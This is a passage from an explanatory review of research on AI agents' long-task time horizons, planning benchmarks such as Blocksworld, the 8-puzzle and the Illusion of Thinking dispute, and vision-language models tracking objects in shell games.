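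Choosing a rhyme resembles planning in one important way, because the model settles on the line's last word and then chooses earlier words that lead to it. But almost any run of words can be steered towards "rabbit" within a line, and no early word makes the rhyme impossible in the way that putting B on C too soon buries A. The model also doesn't need to track a changing state or check whether each word is legal given the previous one. So the couplet refutes the claim that a next-token predictor never looks beyond the next token, but it is weak evidence about whether the same network could plan twenty actions that interfere with each other.

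### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the best-known evidence that agents are getting better at long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. It measures a task's length by how long people take, not how long the model works. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

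To find the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures. If a task takes people a time t, the curve gives the chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
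| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, a revision with more tasks that METR (2026) released in January. In March, METR corrected its analysis, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours. The correction makes little difference to the trend. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress.

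METR's warning about the top of the scale is more serious. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks METR then had. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. If a model completes most of them, its horizon lies beyond the range of the data and has to be extrapolated from the curve. The figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore the highest in the table within the range METR considered reliable.

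METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

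Horizons are much shorter when the agent has to be more reliable. METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only 1 hour 3 minutes. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of that length would imply an 80% horizon of about 4 hours 40 minutes. METR's figure was less than a quarter of that, so some fairly short tasks must be hard for the agent for reasons other than length.

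In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's time horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't tell from the available data whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time might also be wrong.

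Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase in time horizon does not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above half an hour difficulty rose steadily with length. Much of the gain from GPT-4 to the models of early 2025 lies between two minutes and half an hour, so it is less impressive than it looks in the table. The growth from one hour to twelve is entirely above that range and is not inflated in this way.

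A horizon also depends on the harness, the agent program in which METR runs each model and gives it tools, so a better harness can lengthen the horizon with no change in the model. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it added tasks and replaced its evaluation software, and most new estimates fell within the old margins of error. This suggests that the new software did not drive the trend, but those margins were wide.

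The time a task takes a human also doesn't measure how much planning it requires. A programmer may spend 12 hours fixing forty small, unrelated faults and running the tests after each. An agent could complete that task with very little lookahead. Long horizons are therefore good evidence that agents can keep a job going, notice errors and recover, but weaker evidence that they can plan when an early mistake can't be undone.

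### Does the training add anything new?

Critics have suggested that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave this objection its best-known form in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after the training by allowing each k attempts at a problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance on this measure is

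1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a single attempt, the trained models did better. With many attempts, often hundreds, the untrained models caught up and then overtook them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are ten puzzles, and before training a model solves each of them 2% of the time. After training it always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. With one attempt per puzzle, its score rises from 2% to 70%. With 256 attempts per puzzle, the untrained model would solve 99% of the puzzles, while the trained one would still solve 70%. Training has made the model far more useful, but the model can no longer solve three puzzles that it could once solve by luck.

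Replies came within months. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it had. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues questioned the measure instead, because a model with hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, the trained models kept their lead.

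The dispute matters less for planning than it might seem. Suppose a model gets each step of a 30-step task right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a billion attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the figure to 99% per step, the model will complete the task about 74% of the time, even though it could already do each step before. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the original study, described agents as struggling more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for single steps. If that diagnosis was right, reliability was a large part of what they lacked.

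The objection still holds where a task needs an idea that the model never produces, because no attempt succeeds and training has nothing to reinforce. Kargupta and colleagues found evidence that such cases may be less common than failures suggest. When they prompted models to follow the order of steps that had tended to work on similar problems, performance on complex problems improved by up to 66.7%. That figure is the best case, not an average, but it suggests that models often fail to use methods they have. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that training brings out existing abilities, and it supports the expectation that more training will help.

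### Work that is hard to check

Another worry is that the gains are limited to tasks that a program can check. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a research question was worth asking. METR's November update included tasks that can't be checked this way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

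Traces from 2025 support the same conclusion. Kargupta and colleagues found that as problems became less well defined and harder to verify, models fell back on a narrow, rigid set of steps, although a wider variety would have worked better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six recent models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index.

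The technology writer Ramez Naam has made the harshest comparison. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates from company data that agents complete tasks with 80% reliability when the tasks take people about nine minutes at Google, and about 16 minutes at OpenAI after an adjustment in the agents' favour. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours on the chart he reproduces, though other reports give just over three. Some of this gap arises because METR's timings reflect a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. But Naam finds a gap of more than thirtyfold between the company figures and projections for the newest models, which is too large for that difference in speed to explain.

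OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents still fail at most long research tasks but are improving quickly. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents working alone succeeded on 23% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but the tasks were real work.

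The same data suggest that agents' success at a task depends on more than whether the result can be checked. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Writing this code had the lowest success rate even though people can test it. Agents may fail because the code has to fit a large existing system, or because a proper test is slow and expensive, which would make the task a poor one to practise on.

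Computation may run short as well. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, estimates that horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning started as a small part of the computing budget, so companies could multiply it several times over without spending much more in total. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budget. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR looked for signs of a slowdown at Anthropic. METR found that the company's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, and saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that forecast, and warned that the index it used consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the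 real improvement.

### What this predicts for objects and physical action

In principle, object tracking is easy to check. A program that draws a shell game can record which cup hides the ball and automatically reward the right answer. On this view, models should improve first at tracking objects in written descriptions, because developers can easily produce millions of checkable puzzles. Tracking hidden objects in simulated video should improve next, once developers train models on it. Tracking objects in real rooms should take longer, because somebody has to record where everything was.

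Physical action will probably improve last. A developer can run thousands of text attempts at once, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. A million one-minute attempts would take a single robot almost two years of running nonstop, and someone would have to put the cups back after each one. Simulators avoid much of this, but a policy that works in a simulator may fail when a real cup is heavier or more slippery than the simulated one.

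The earlier evidence on objects suggests that training closes the gap mainly in the abilities that models practise. If reinforcement learning on mathematics and code taught reasoning that carried over to everything, reasoning models should have done better throughout the CoreCognition test, but they showed no clear advantage on most of its abilities. When researchers instead retrained V-JEPA 2's predictor on scenes with balls in boxes, it soon learned to place the hidden ball correctly, although that training used prediction and not rewards. Failures in models that have never practised on hidden objects therefore don't count against this explanation, but continued failures after long training on many varied, checkable scenes would.

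## Can models now solve planning problems?

Formal planning problems are a good test of these explanations because a program can check every step of an answer. If next-word prediction only reconstructs plans from similar ones in the training text, even the newest models should fail on new problems with unfamiliar names. If the early models only lacked suitable training and time to think, reasoning models should do far better than their immediate predecessors, even on problems with meaningless names. Experience of physical objects should hardly matter, since conventional planning programs solve the same problems without it.

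### What models could do in 2024

The results from 2024 are now outdated, but people still quote them. In 2022, soon after the release of GPT-3, a group that included Valmeekam and Kambhampati built PlanBench, a collection of planning problems for language models. Its Blocksworld problems are small. According to Corrêa and colleagues, they have at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 actions or fewer.

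PlanBench also has a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which changes the words but not the underlying problem. For example, the rule "you may pick up a block only if the block is clear and your hand is empty" could become "you may vork a zib only if the zib is frell and your hesk is empty." A planning program is unaffected by the change, but a person would probably slow down and make more mistakes, so a somewhat lower score on the disguised version doesn't prove that a model can't plan.

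The early models did much worse than that. *LLMs Still Can't Plan* reported that they had trouble with even small Mystery problems, while a planning program solved every one. Even the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview fell as plans got longer, and the paper concluded that its gains over earlier models were neither general nor robust. *ACPBench* (2024) tested parts of planning, such as whether an action is possible in a given state and what would be true after it. o1 did notably better than earlier models on its multiple-choice questions but no better on its yes/no questions.

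### New problems from a planning competition

Corrêa and colleagues tested whether these conclusions still hold. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, where researchers compare their planning programs, and generated 45 new problems for each. The largest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks.

The other domains are just as varied. In Childsnack, an agent makes sandwiches and serves them to children, some of whom have allergies. In Floortile, robots paint a pattern on a floor, and in Miconic, a lift takes passengers to their floors. In Rovers, planetary vehicles collect samples and send back data. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. In Spanner, an agent collects spanners and tightens nuts at a gate. In Transport, vehicles deliver packages.

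Each model received the rules and the problem in the formal language that planning programs read, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A checking program verified every plan. Three planning programs ran on the same problems, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each. The strongest was Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks. Another was LAMA, an older program that researchers often use for comparison.

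The table gives the number of problems solved out of 45. The second column shows the length of the longest plan LAMA found in each domain, as a rough guide to how long the answers can be.

| Domain | Longest LAMA plan | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 1,194 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | 252 | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
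| Floortile | 62 | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | 1,438 | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 1,194 | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 860 | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 21 | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | 212 | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All 360 | | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best planning program, Scorpion Maidu, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, which solved 204. Language models can therefore now solve such problems, but Gemini's lead is small and depends on the choice of domains. It solved 36 more problems than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner, and 25 fewer in the other six domains together. Someone who knew in advance which of the three planning programs was best in each domain could have used them to solve 253 problems.

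Childsnack and Spanner both involve repeating the same few actions, and Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well on such problems. Once a solver has worked out how to tighten one nut in Spanner, it can repeat much the same steps for the rest.

Chance also affects the scores, because each model attempted each problem only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems with disguised names than with ordinary ones, and the earlier Gemini 3 Pro solved four more in Blocksworld. Disguising the names shouldn't make a problem easier, so a difference of four in one domain probably means little.

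Gemini's clearest losses were in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban, where plans can run to hundreds of steps, but the causes probably differ. Miconic needs little foresight, since a lift that fetches one passenger at a time will eventually deliver everyone, and all three planning programs solved all 45 of its problems. So Gemini's nine failures there look more like slips in a very long answer than an inability to find a plan. Sokoban does need foresight, because a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there, and even Scorpion Maidu solved fewer than half of the Sokoban problems.

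Long answers are possible, however. GPT-5 produced a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps. A model that never corrected its mistakes would need an error rate of about one in 2,500 steps to have an even chance of completing a plan that long.

OpenAI's older models provide the best evidence that training on reasoning problems improved planning. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think this training probably explains GPT-5's higher score. The versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in the study date from April and August 2025. They differ in other ways, but a tenfold increase from less than four months of ordinary progress would be surprising.

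Language models need much more hardware than planning programs to solve these problems. The planning programs ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 problems, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips to run. A planning program also returns only valid plans, whereas somebody has to check a language model's plan before relying on it. A planning program is usually still the better choice for a company that already has a formal description of its problem.

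### What the disguise shows

When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the problems with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer problems, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer, and GPT-4.1, which had solved 20, solved none. Names still help, but they no longer make much difference for the best model in the study.

Gemini regularly recognised the disguised problems in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in the other four domains. The disguise lowered its total by seven problems in each group, from 104 to 97 in the four recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained Gemini's success on the disguised problems, its total should have fallen far more in the domains it didn't recognise.

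This is good evidence against simple recall, though a model could use a method it learned in training without naming the domain it came from. GPT-5, by contrast, lost 30 of its 73 solved problems in the domains that Gemini recognised, and only 23 of 132 in the other four. Corrêa and colleagues do not report checking whether GPT-5 recognised any domain, so the reason is unclear.

Kambhampati's group used disguised problems to argue that models retrieve plans rather than construct them. That argument no longer works in its original form for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A weaker version survives, because the model may be applying general methods learned from many planning problems. In Blocksworld, it often used the simple method of first putting every block on the table. Sokoban has no comparably simple method, but Gemini still solved 14 of the 45 disguised Sokoban problems.

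### Finding the shortest plan

GPT-5's 1,729-step lift plan was valid but at least 291 steps longer than it needed to be, since the planning program LAMA solved every problem in the lift domain, Miconic, in 1,438 steps or fewer. Corrêa and colleagues describe finding a shortest plan as fundamentally harder than finding a valid one, and say planning programs keep a decisive advantage at it.

A study by Google DeepMind researchers seems at first to contradict this. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld and found that most of its valid plans were as short as possible. In most of their problems, the solver has to dig certain blocks out of different towers and stack them in a new one. The shortest plan then has

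2 · (number of blocks on top of the wanted ones) + 2 · (number of wanted blocks − 1)

actions. Each block in the way has to move once, as does each wanted block except the bottom one, and every move takes two actions. In one of their problems, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks lie on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 · 10 + 2 · 1 = 22 actions.

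The researchers made the problems larger and larger in four ways, and compared Gemini 3 Pro with LAMA.

| What grows | Problems | Gemini: valid plans | Gemini: shortest plans | LAMA: valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the towers, with one wanted block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Number of towers, with one wanted block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Height, number of towers and number of wanted blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
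| Number of towers, with two wanted blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

These counts come from the paper's detailed tables. Its main text gives a success rate of about 58% for the last row, which doesn't match the table's 18 valid plans out of 50. The success rates are low partly because the largest problems need more than 1,000 actions. Some of Gemini's valid plans were impressive, including one that solved a problem with 104 towers in 766 actions, the fewest possible.

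The comparison with LAMA is less impressive, because Bohnet and colleagues gave LAMA only 60 seconds per problem. With 30 minutes, LAMA solved 28 of the 45 Blocksworld problems in the competition study. A program that guarantees shortest plans also failed on nearly every problem within 60 seconds.

The problems in the first three rows are also a special case, because each wanted block is in its own tower and digging one out never interferes with another. A solver can therefore produce a shortest plan by moving only the blocks in the way, without comparing alternatives. In general, finding the shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, as *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out, which means no known method is fast on every large problem.

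When each tower has two wanted blocks, the solver has to decide how to clear one without wasting moves on the other. On these problems, only five of Gemini's 18 valid plans were as short as possible, and the rest were 20% to 46% too long. LAMA found the shortest possible plans for the problems with eight and ten towers, but Gemini didn't.

Gemini's token use fits this interpretation. It wrote about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest possible plan, however long that plan was. If it had been comparing many possible plans, its token use would probably have grown faster than plan length. Summaries of its chain of thought describe a fixed procedure in which it finds the block it needs, lists everything on top of it and removes those blocks in order.

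But even this procedure is more than the critics of next-word prediction would have expected. Bohnet and colleagues compare the problem to the star graph on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's models could only guess which arm to follow. The table is the centre of the star and each tower is an arm. The prompt lists in random order which block is on which, so the model has to reconstruct the towers before it can tell which one to dig into. Gemini 3 Pro could do this among dozens of towers. It could also do it when the researchers rewrote the problems as abstract graphs with no mention of blocks, solving 14 of the 33 problems in the third row.

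### Sliding tiles and single steps

The 8-puzzle is much smaller than these problems, but models have done worse on it. It has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame, and the solver slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. There are 181,440 solvable starting positions, and each can be solved in 31 moves or fewer. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1 8B on 50 of these positions, without tools.

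GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% of the puzzles when given only the rules, 22% when also given three worked examples, and 30% when the examples demonstrated a search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in 150 attempts, and Llama solved none. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 161 of the 360 competition problems, so its planning ability clearly varied a lot between kinds of problem.

One likely reason is that the tiles get in each other's way. To put the last tile of a row in place, a solver usually has to move a correct tile out and bring it back later. Kambhampati's group had said that models do better when actions don't interfere with each other, and in the 8-puzzle nearly all actions interfere. Another reason is that models lost track of the board. In one attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro slid tile 6 down but wrote out a board on which tile 2 had also moved. A later move looked legal on that board but was illegal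 on the real one.

To help with this, Schepanowski and Ling let the models continue from the last legal position up to three times, and told them what had gone wrong and how long the shortest solution was. GPT-5-Thinking's best score rose to 68%. It took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average for each puzzle it solved, and used about 49 moves where 21 would have been enough. No other model scored above 18%.

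The researchers then took over the record-keeping entirely. On each turn, a model received the current board, a list of the legal moves and its own previous move, and had to answer with a single number. A program made the move and prompted the model again, up to 50 times. None of the models solved any puzzles. Every GPT-5-Thinking attempt ended because the model returned to an earlier position. GPT-5-mini mostly reached the move limit, making about 47 moves on average and finishing only about six tile-steps closer to the goal.

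Schepanowski and Ling overstate their case when they take this as evidence that the models can't plan even when they don't have to track the board, because the test changed more than the tracking. Every call started afresh, so the model could not carry a plan from one turn to the next. It also received no list of the positions it had already visited, so it could not detect that it was going round a long loop. The researchers say that models often ignored the instruction not to undo the last move, which is a plain error that the missing list doesn't explain. The prompt also asked for the move that "makes the most progress toward the goal", which encourages the greedy choice that fails when a solver has to move a correct tile out of place.

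Still, a capable planner could have worked out a full solution on every turn and given the first move of that solution. GPT-5-Thinking evidently didn't do this reliably. The study is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 were weak at this puzzle without tools. It doesn't include Gemini 3.1 Pro. Schepanowski and Ling also acknowledge that 50 instances of one puzzle are a narrow basis for general conclusions.

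*ACPBench Hard*, which tests single steps of planning, raises a similar problem. It replaces the yes/no and multiple-choice questions of its predecessor, ACPBench, with open ones. With few exceptions, the models scored below 65%, and the paper says that they lack even the basic ability to identify which actions are possible in a given state. A model with this weakness could still produce valid plans of several hundred steps, because each step requires only one possible and useful action, whereas a list of all the possible actions is wrong if it omits one. The paper's summary refers to "current frontier language models" and reasoning models without naming them, so its scores can't be compared with those of GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

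### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about planning puzzles concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), in which researchers at Apple reported that models' performance collapsed on larger puzzles. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

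Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to almost zero on larger ones, at around eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi. The reasoning models also wrote less as they approached that point, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a fundamental limit on what such models can gain from longer reasoning. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests instead that the models had implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish.

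In an extra experiment, the researchers gave the models a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so the models only had to carry it out. Surprisingly, they still failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

Critics replied that some of the larger puzzles were impossible to answer. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculated that each move in Tower of Hanoi takes about eight tokens to write. A solution for 13 discs has 8,191 moves and needs about 65,500 tokens, more than the 64,000-token limit. Other critics had noticed that some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people.

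Both objections were correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the affected puzzles from a revised version. But neither explains the main result. Eight discs need 255 moves, far below the limit, and models typically made their first illegal move around move 40. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Khan and colleagues also pointed out that small errors add up over a long answer. Shojaee and colleagues turned off random token sampling in DeepSeek-R1, and the collapse remained. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but a model can also make mistakes when it always picks the most probable token. With random sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disc puzzle 18% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly, it would make about one error every 150 moves, and the same error rate would give a success rate of 43% with seven discs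 and 3% with nine. A steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* instead asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and the models nearly always succeeded. Shojaee and colleagues replied that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning.

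The two sides disagree less about the Tower of Hanoi than they appear to. The models could write the method as a program, but they couldn't carry it out in text for 255 moves. This is a weakness in an agent that has to act step by step, but it isn't a failure to find a plan, since a simple rule gives the right move at each point.

River Crossing is better evidence of trouble with planning itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of the five-disc tower but failed on River Crossing with three pairs, usually within the first few moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so the models may have had little practice with them. Khan and colleagues later found that OpenAI's o4-mini, without tools, failed with five pairs and sometimes declared the puzzle "logically impossible". With access to a programming language, it solved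 a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Khan and colleagues tried only a few cases, and o4-mini, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is a model from 2025.

The work on Blocksworld, the fourth of Apple's puzzles, is the closest thing to a rerun of Apple's tests on newer models. Gemini 3 Pro's plans of more than 600 actions and GPT-5's lift plan of 1,729 steps are well beyond the length at which earlier models collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi, so that collapse was not due to a fixed limit on all models that reason in text. But Gemini 3 Pro's plans also became unreliable at a few hundred actions, so newer models may still collapse on larger problems.

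### Planning with missing information

In all these tests, the prompt gives the complete starting state and rules. The best models can now often find a valid plan under these conditions, even when the names are meaningless. They can also find the shortest plan, but much less often when parts of the goal interfere with each other. The tests don't show whether models can plan when some of the facts are missing.

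In the earlier example of fetching a book from a locked room, suppose the key is in one of four drawers. If the prompt specifies which drawer, the plan is a simple sequence of actions. If it doesn't, there are four possible starting states, and no fixed sequence is efficient for all of them. The agent needs a plan with conditions, such as "open the first drawer, take the key if it is there, and otherwise open the second".

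Researchers describe this situation with a set B of all the states that could be the real one. An action a changes every state in the set, so the new set is

B′ = { result(s, a) : s ∈ B },

and an observation then removes the states that don't match what the agent sees. Opening an empty drawer, for example, reduces the four possibilities to three. The set can be very large. Ten unknown facts that may each be true or false allow 1,024 possible states, and twenty allow more than a million. A good plan must also include actions whose only purpose is to find something out, which none of the problems in this section require. Even in the step-by-step version of the 8-puzzle, the model could always see the whole board.

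Language models could have an advantage over conventional planning programs when information is missing. A planning program needs a formal description of the problem before it can start, while a language model may guess from general knowledge that keys are often in drawers. Corrêa and colleagues consider handling incomplete descriptions one of the strengths of language models and suggest combining it with the guarantees of planning programs. But an agent that opens drawers also has to remember which ones it has searched and where it left the key, and a correct plan is of little use if the agent forgets either.

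## Can models keep track of objects and changing situations?

Suppose someone drops a key into a bag and carries the bag to another room. An agent that needs the key has to update its record of where the key is. If the agent works in text, it reads a sentence describing the change, but if it works from video, it has to notice the change first. Until recently, vision-language models were very bad at noticing such changes.

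### The shell game with identical cups

Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, tested models on short computer-drawn videos. One of three cups rises to show a red ball and comes down over it. Five swaps follow, each between two cups, and the model must say whether the ball ends up on the left, in the middle or on the right. A second set of videos uses three playing cards, with the queen of hearts face up at the start. The cups look identical, as do the backs of the cards, so no later frame shows the answer. Each swap takes two seconds, so even a model that receives one frame per second gets enough frames to follow it.

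Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 34% on the cups, where guessing would give 33%. All the other existing models, with or without reasoning training, were also near chance. With two cups, models were right about half the time, and with four, about a quarter of the time, which also matches guessing.

Most models were nearly perfect when the cups didn't move. This version tests only object permanence, and not very strictly, because the opening frames show where the ball is. A single swap lowered accuracy sharply, and a few more reduced it to chance. The models could locate a hidden ball but couldn't follow it once its cup moved. This result is easier to interpret than those from the hidden-reward tasks in the Animal-AI experiment, where models could also fail because they steered poorly.

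Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash were exceptions. When nothing moved, they often identified the right cup and then described a long series of swaps that never happened. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the start of the video instead of at the end, both models were almost always right. They may have recognised a shell game and described the swaps that usually happen in one.

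### Shortcuts in an older test

Gemini 3 Pro had scored much higher, at 80%, on the Perception Test, an older collection of real recordings. Liu and Lee examined the 189 clips of cup games in its test split, the part set aside for scoring models, and found that a model could answer some of them from a single frame. In some of these clips the cups differed in appearance or were transparent, and a few ran long enough to show someone lifting the cups. After the researchers removed these clips, 107 questions remained, and Gemini 3 Pro got 36% of them right. On the 65 clips with exactly three cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%.

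Shortcuts explain at most part of Gemini 3 Pro's fall from 80% to 31%. The model answered 39 of the 107 remaining questions correctly. If each clip has one question, getting all 82 removed clips right would have raised its score to only 64% on the full 189. The 80% is therefore probably its score on the whole test split of 3,525 videos, most of which have no cup game. The filtering also removed clips without swaps, which are easy, and clips with two cups, where guessing succeeds half the time. The 31% is still good evidence that the model could not follow real cups, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much it relied on shortcuts.

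### Why following swaps is hard in theory

Liu and Lee also asked whether a network of the usual design could solve the game at all. For example, the game could have five identical cups, labelled A to E, with a ball under A.

| Positions that change places | Cups in positions 1 to 5 | Position of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E | 3 |
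| 4 and 5 | B C A E D | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | B C E A D | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | C B E A D | 4 |

The order matters. If the first two swaps came in the opposite order, the ball would be in position 2 after them, not position 3. Mathematicians call each rearrangement a permutation, and carrying out one after another composes them. The overall rearrangement after n swaps is

π = σₙ ∘ … ∘ σ₂ ∘ σ₁,

where σ₁ is the first swap and acts first.

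A solver can combine the swaps in pairs instead of working through them one at a time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one rearrangement is left. Eight swaps take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly as swaps are added, but without limit. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of rounds before it produces a token.

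Liu and Lee prove that tracking k identical objects is NC¹-complete for any fixed k of five or more, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹. This class contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Earlier research had shown that transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class where the circuit's depth must stay the same however long the input is. NC¹ contains every problem in TC⁰, and most researchers believe it contains others too, but nobody has proved that it does.

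If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track five or more identical objects through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps unless it writes down intermediate steps. Writing them down helps because each new token becomes input for another pass through all the layers, so computation can grow with the number of swaps.

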